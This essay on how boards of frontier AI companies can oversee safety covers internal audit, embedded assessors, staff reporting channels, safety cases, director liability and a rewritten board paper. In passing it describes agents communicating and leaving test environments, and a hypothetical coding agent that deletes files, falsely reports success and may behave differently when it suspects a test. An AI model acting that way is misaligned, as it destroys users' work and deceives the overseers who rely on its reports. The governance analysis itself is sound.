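Part-time directors can't read the records of thousands of tests, but they can employ someone who does. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI companies copy a practice common in banks. Internal auditors work inside the company but report to the board rather than the chief executive. They check how well other staff run the safety tests and manage the risks. If the head of risk told the board that the danger from a new model was low, the head of audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate.

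Schuett suggests several things the auditors could check. They could examine how the company decides which evaluations to run, since a problem may go unreported if nobody tests for it. They could sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who interpret them often built the model and want to release it. They could use early results to predict later ones, to learn how well the tests generalise. They could also interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is keeping to its own safety policy or following it only superficially.

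Such an auditor might have noticed something wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff closed an alert about agents using a message board. Suppose a company closes 600 alerts in a quarter, six of them wrongly, and an auditor reopens 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the six is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

An auditor who knows enough to worry about agents that communicate or leave their test environment could concentrate on alerts about that behavior. If there are 100 such alerts and they include all six mistakes, reopening 60 of them gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which alerts to reopen. A former bank auditor with no knowledge of AI might instead check only that every alert had a signature. Schuett accepts that audit works only as well as the people who do it.

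The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These are correlations, and well-run firms may be more likely to have good auditors. Fraud is also an old problem with well-known signs, whereas an AI model may misbehave in a way nobody has seen before.

When Schuett wrote, no leading AI company appeared to have an internal audit function of this kind. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need, whether to employ them or hire them from outside, and how often they should report. More auditing isn't always better, because boards that receive uncoordinated reports from compliance, security and outside auditors can suffer from what Schuett calls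 "assurance fatigue". NHS directors with too many overlapping demands face a similar problem.

He worries most that senior managers will capture the auditors. A head of audit who depends on the chief executive for a budget and a bonus will learn which findings are unwelcome. The board's committee can reduce that risk if it, rather than the chief executive, hires the head of audit and sets the audit budget, and if it meets the head of audit regularly without executives in the room.

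It can take an auditor to establish even basic facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders had to weigh one account against the other, whereas an auditor could have gone to see who was still doing the work and how many people that was.

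### Reviewers from outside

Internal auditors know the company well, but they work for it. Outside reviewers can bring methods and doubts that nobody inside has, if they stay long enough to learn how the company works. METR had only six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a longer-term arrangement in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure space on its premises. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, publication, and disagreements between the assessors and the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators.

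If an assessor thinks a model is unsafe and the executive in charge of releasing it decides the matter, the directors may never hear about the disagreement. The Countess of Chester's directors relied on their medical director to brief the visiting doctors, and Nottingham's trust received six critical reviews that led to no lasting change. An AI company's board could avoid both mistakes fairly easily if its safety committee wrote the reviewers' question itself, heard the answer from them with no executives present, and set a date to check what the company had done about it. No one has tested whether this makes AI safer, so the case for it rests on what went wrong in hospitals that didn't do it.

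The main objection is that reviewers need the company to invite them back, so they may soften a finding without noticing, as an accountant might for a large client. A legal requirement would help, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by dropping its reviewers altogether. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the first such state law, which requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Companies could still choose a lenient auditor unless somebody sets standards for auditors, as accountancy regulators do. OpenAI has backed two California bills, AB 1405 on auditor standards and SB 813 on independent safety assessments.

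Directors should be careful with outside grades as well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI ranked first in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it worked with varied outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. A director at Anthropic can take the ranking as evidence that the company compares well with its rivals, but it doesn't establish that the company's next model is safe. Stafford's rating of "good" similarly gave directors little information about Ward 10.

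### What staff would tell a director

Some of the most useful warnings come from people whose job doesn't include writing reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and to update anyone who does each month on what the company is doing about it. At least once a quarter, the company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

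This improves on a system in which executives decide what the board hears, but it covers less than directors might suppose. It protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The tester who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off would have fallen far short of that standard. The reports are also only quarterly, and OpenAI had its first warning less than two months before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, so a report could easily have reached the directors too late.

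A board could go beyond what the law requires by opening the reporting channel to all staff and contractors, accepting vague concerns, and having anything urgent sent to the committee's chair within a day. Directors should read reports as they were written, because someone summarizing them might file "it tells me it's finished when it isn't" under product quality. In a small team, though, a report's wording can identify the writer, for example if only one of five people worked on the test it describes. The person who runs the channel should ask the writer what to remove before passing the report on.

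Directors can also talk to testers directly. A committee member could spend an hour a month with two testers, chosen by lottery so that managers can't choose only cheerful ones and nobody looks like an informer. The director could ask what they would test with two more weeks, which result they would least like to defend in public, and what they have stopped reporting because nobody acted on it. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI alignment for years, could probably follow the answers in detail, but a director without technical training can still ask a tester to demonstrate on a screen what happened.

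The company also has to act on what staff say. In the trial of visits to American hospital wards, staff tended to become more positive where managers fixed small problems quickly or took responsibility themselves. So if a tester says that a broken logging tool has been hiding errors for weeks, somebody should fix it that week and tell the tester.

Executives may object that directors who talk to junior staff undermine managers and pick up half-understood gossip. Both will sometimes happen, but directors can limit the damage by listening without giving orders and by taking what they hear to the executive responsible before drawing conclusions. Directors have only a few days a month for the whole job, so they'll have to drop something else to make time for these conversations, ideally a presentation of results that everyone has already read.

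Fear is harder to deal with. The three people OpenAI fired said their colleagues were afraid to speak, and a tester who is afraid may tell a director that everything is fine, particularly in the first conversation. The directors would need to keep coming back and find out what later happened to the people who had been frank.

### Safety cases and the people who argue against them

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that agents in training cannot reach the internet, and support the claim with the network's settings, a month of logs and the results of attempts to connect from inside. A safety case is much better than a list of scores, because the reader can see which conclusion each piece of evidence supports and challenge the weakest part of the argument.

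OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says that several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers who lead the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

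By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had adopted safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Some of the company's measures are easy to check. For example, staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A director could ask for a demonstration and time it.

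Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has been the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) argues that they invite confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. A team that has to show its system is safe will look for reasons to think it is, and will probably find some. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Andrew Rae, summarising her view in a discussion among safety engineers (*NYTimes*, 2014), added that the regulator who reads the case can fall into the same way of thinking as its writers.

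The loss of a British military aircraft fits her argument. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol plane that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official review, by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and blamed a "culture of paper safety". According to the review, people had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They were comfort-seeking when they wrote the safety case, because they used it to document what they already believed.

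Other engineers think Leveson has blamed the wrong thing. In 2014 Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve designs for America's civil aviation regulator don't suffer from it "in spades". His question is weaker now, because two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and congressional investigators then criticised the regulator for leaving too much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff. In a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor pointed out that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and reported having seen no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases.

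Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some criticisms of them as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write the case after they have finished the design, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that one could ask the same hard questions about any safety activity. That seems right, and a list of passed tests is at least as open to confirmation bias as a safety case, because it contains no argument to attack.

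OpenAI's vetoes would be a strong protection if the reviewers judged independently. If each of three managers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if all three read the same persuasive case that the system is safe, they may all overlook the same thing, and the chance could be little better than 50%. A fourth veto would then add almost nothing. The company needs somebody who starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

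A separate team could be given the sole task of finding a way the system could cause serious harm even if every fact in the safety case were true. It would have the same access as the writers of the safety case and a deadline before the decision. In the internet example, the network settings might be correct and the logs clean, but agents might still be able to send messages through an internal service that downloads software for them. The team would give its rebuttal directly to the board's committee, so that the directors read both it and the safety case before hearing from the executives.

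The opponents will always find something, and a flawed argument doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that many systems with poor safety cases have turned out to be acceptably safe. Directors therefore have to ask which flaws would matter and what it would take to fix them. The exercise could also become a ritual in which everyone expects a rebuttal and nobody reads it. Directors can check by looking back after a year to see whether any rebuttal changed a decision. If none did, either the company's safety cases were excellent or the opponents were there only for show.

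### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial company, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and then pay attention to the reports. They can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have, but not for honest mistakes. The judge in *Caremark* thought such a claim was possibly the hardest in company law to win.

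*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell, an ice-cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received worrying reports for years, while the board heard mostly favourable news. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

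In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss it regularly, and that they accepted managers' reassurances after the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so the courts never decided whether the allegations were true. Both rulings require directors only to try in good faith to find out about safety, not to be right about it.

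An AI company whose directors never discussed the safety of its models would be in an awkward position under these rulings. Delaware's courts have been more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks, and SB 53 makes part of AI safety a legal duty. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. If a director learns that the company skipped a test it promised to run, the omission may be a breach of the law as well as a technical problem.

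European rules cover a company's internal behavior in more detail. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies should make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing serious risks, and have someone, such as a head of internal audit, give that body assurance about how the company manages them. Companies should also have a healthy risk culture. The chapter lists signs of one, including that staff are free to challenge decisions, that they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that people use reporting channels and managers act on the reports.

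The last of these signs is the most informative. Many NHS staff feel safe raising concerns but don't expect anyone to act on them, and an AI company could have the same problem. Its board could check for this by picking ten concerns from the past year and finding out what changed after each one.

The law can also push boards towards the wrong kind of effort, because *Marchand* gives them a strong reason to have a system for hearing bad news but a rather weaker one to make it work well. Shareholders' lawyers in such cases rely heavily on minutes, because those are the records they can get. An AI company's lawyers could easily arrange for every set of minutes to include a paragraph on safety, much as Stafford's board secretary wrote with the regulator in mind. That might protect the directors in court without telling them anything about safety.

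### Rewriting a one-page board paper

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that writes software, and the directors receive this paper:

> For the release of the new coding agent, all 40 safety evaluations passed. There are no issues to escalate. Management asks the board to note the results.

The paper gives directors nothing to decide and no reason to ask a question, even if every word of it is true. A better version would still fit on a page.

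| | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the agent on Thursday, or wait two weeks for the missing tests below. Management prefers Thursday. |
| What we tested | All 40 results were within our limits. The closest was for wrongly deleting files. Our limit is 1% of runs, and the agent did it once in 200. |
| What we did not test | Jobs longer than eight hours, which we expect to be 2% of use. Two agents working on the same files. Whether the agent behaves differently when we remove signs that it is in a test. |
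| Who disagrees | Two of our nine testers would not release it. One writes: "It tells me it's finished when it isn't." The head of safety would release it with a four-hour limit on jobs. |
| Near misses | In an earlier test, the agent wrongly deleted files in three runs out of 200 and reported success each time. We reworded the instructions and ran the test again. We do not know why it happened. |
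| What would change our minds | Before release: any sign that the agent behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. After release: more than five confirmed wrong deletions in a day. The head of safety can then withdraw the agent without asking anyone. |

The near misses cast doubt on the result in the second row. An agent with a true deletion rate of 1% would delete files at most once in 200 runs about 40% of the time, so the pass is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit. If rewording the instructions made no difference, the two tests can be combined, giving four deletions in 400 runs, or exactly 1%. A director who saw only "passed" could not have known that the company was so close to its limit, or that it had passed on the second attempt.

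The untested jobs may worry directors more. At a million jobs a day, 2% would be 20,000 long jobs that the company knows very little about. The head of safety's suggestion deals with most of that risk at once and lets the company release on Thursday. Directors would not have learned about the danger or this easy compromise from the original paper.

AI companies already record some information that could help their boards look for problems. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's serious risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Including these conditions and caveats in the board's reports would take almost no extra work.

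If the manager responsible for the release fills in the whole page, they may soon start writing "nobody" under "Who disagrees". The testers should write their own sentences, the opposing team should supply the list of untested hazards, and an auditor should occasionally compare the near misses with the original logs. Even then, people may learn to give the board a harmless disagreement each month. Directors could guard against this by rereading old papers after something goes wrong, to see whether the problem was listed.

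### The price of looking

Each of these practices will produce false alarms. Suppose the board decides that a written objection from any tester delays a release by two days while somebody investigates. Testers object to nine of the year's 24 releases, and three of the nine turn out to be bad. The company has lost 18 days, or six for each bad release it stopped. That delay would be worthwhile if the three would have leaked customers' data, but not if they had only minor faults, such as using too many exclamation marks. The board can adjust the rule as it learns, for instance by keeping the two-day delay only for objections about deception or security.

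Vetoes produce false alarms too. If three managers each wrongly block 5% of sound training runs, and they judge independently, together they'll block about 14%. A company that finds this too expensive could let any of them order a short pause and require stronger evidence for a long one. That would be better than choosing more agreeable managers, which the company may be tempted to do.

Commercial pressure makes all this harder, because a delay costs the company money at once, and the company may never find out what the delay prevented. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the test of Anthropic's commitments will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider purpose. That gives directors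 legal room to put safety ahead of profit, but according to experts cited in the article, companies also have wide leeway to decide whether they are serving the public.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, though a month later the company delayed its next major training run. Directors who want to keep such delays possible should agree on the conditions for them early, before the launch date is public and customers are waiting. They should also consider how executives are paid, because an executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model by June is more likely to doubt a tester who reports a problem in May.

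Fear of lawsuits may be the strongest reason not to put problems in writing for the board. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a board paper that lists a near miss and two dissenting testers would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. A cautious company lawyer might advise executives to raise such things only by telephone, or to send them through the legal department so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege. In the United States, that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. And if only the lawyers know about the near miss, the engineers working on the next model won't learn from it.

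American hospitals have had the same worry. Since 2005 a federal law has let them share reports of errors with approved safety organisations while keeping much of that material out of malpractice cases, so that staff can analyse mistakes candidly. AI companies have no protection this broad. California's SB 53 exempts the incident reports they send to the state from its public records law, but a court can still order a company to hand over its own documents. Lawmakers could similarly protect analyses of near misses, as long as the basic facts stayed available to courts and the public. Otherwise, companies could use the protection to hide evidence of harm.

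Until then, directors have to choose between two legal risks. A record of warnings can show that they knew about a danger, while *Marchand* and Boeing suggest that an empty record can support the argument that they never tried to find out. The most damaging document would show a warning and no response. A board can avoid this by recording, next to each warning, who checked it, what they found and why the directors decided as they did.
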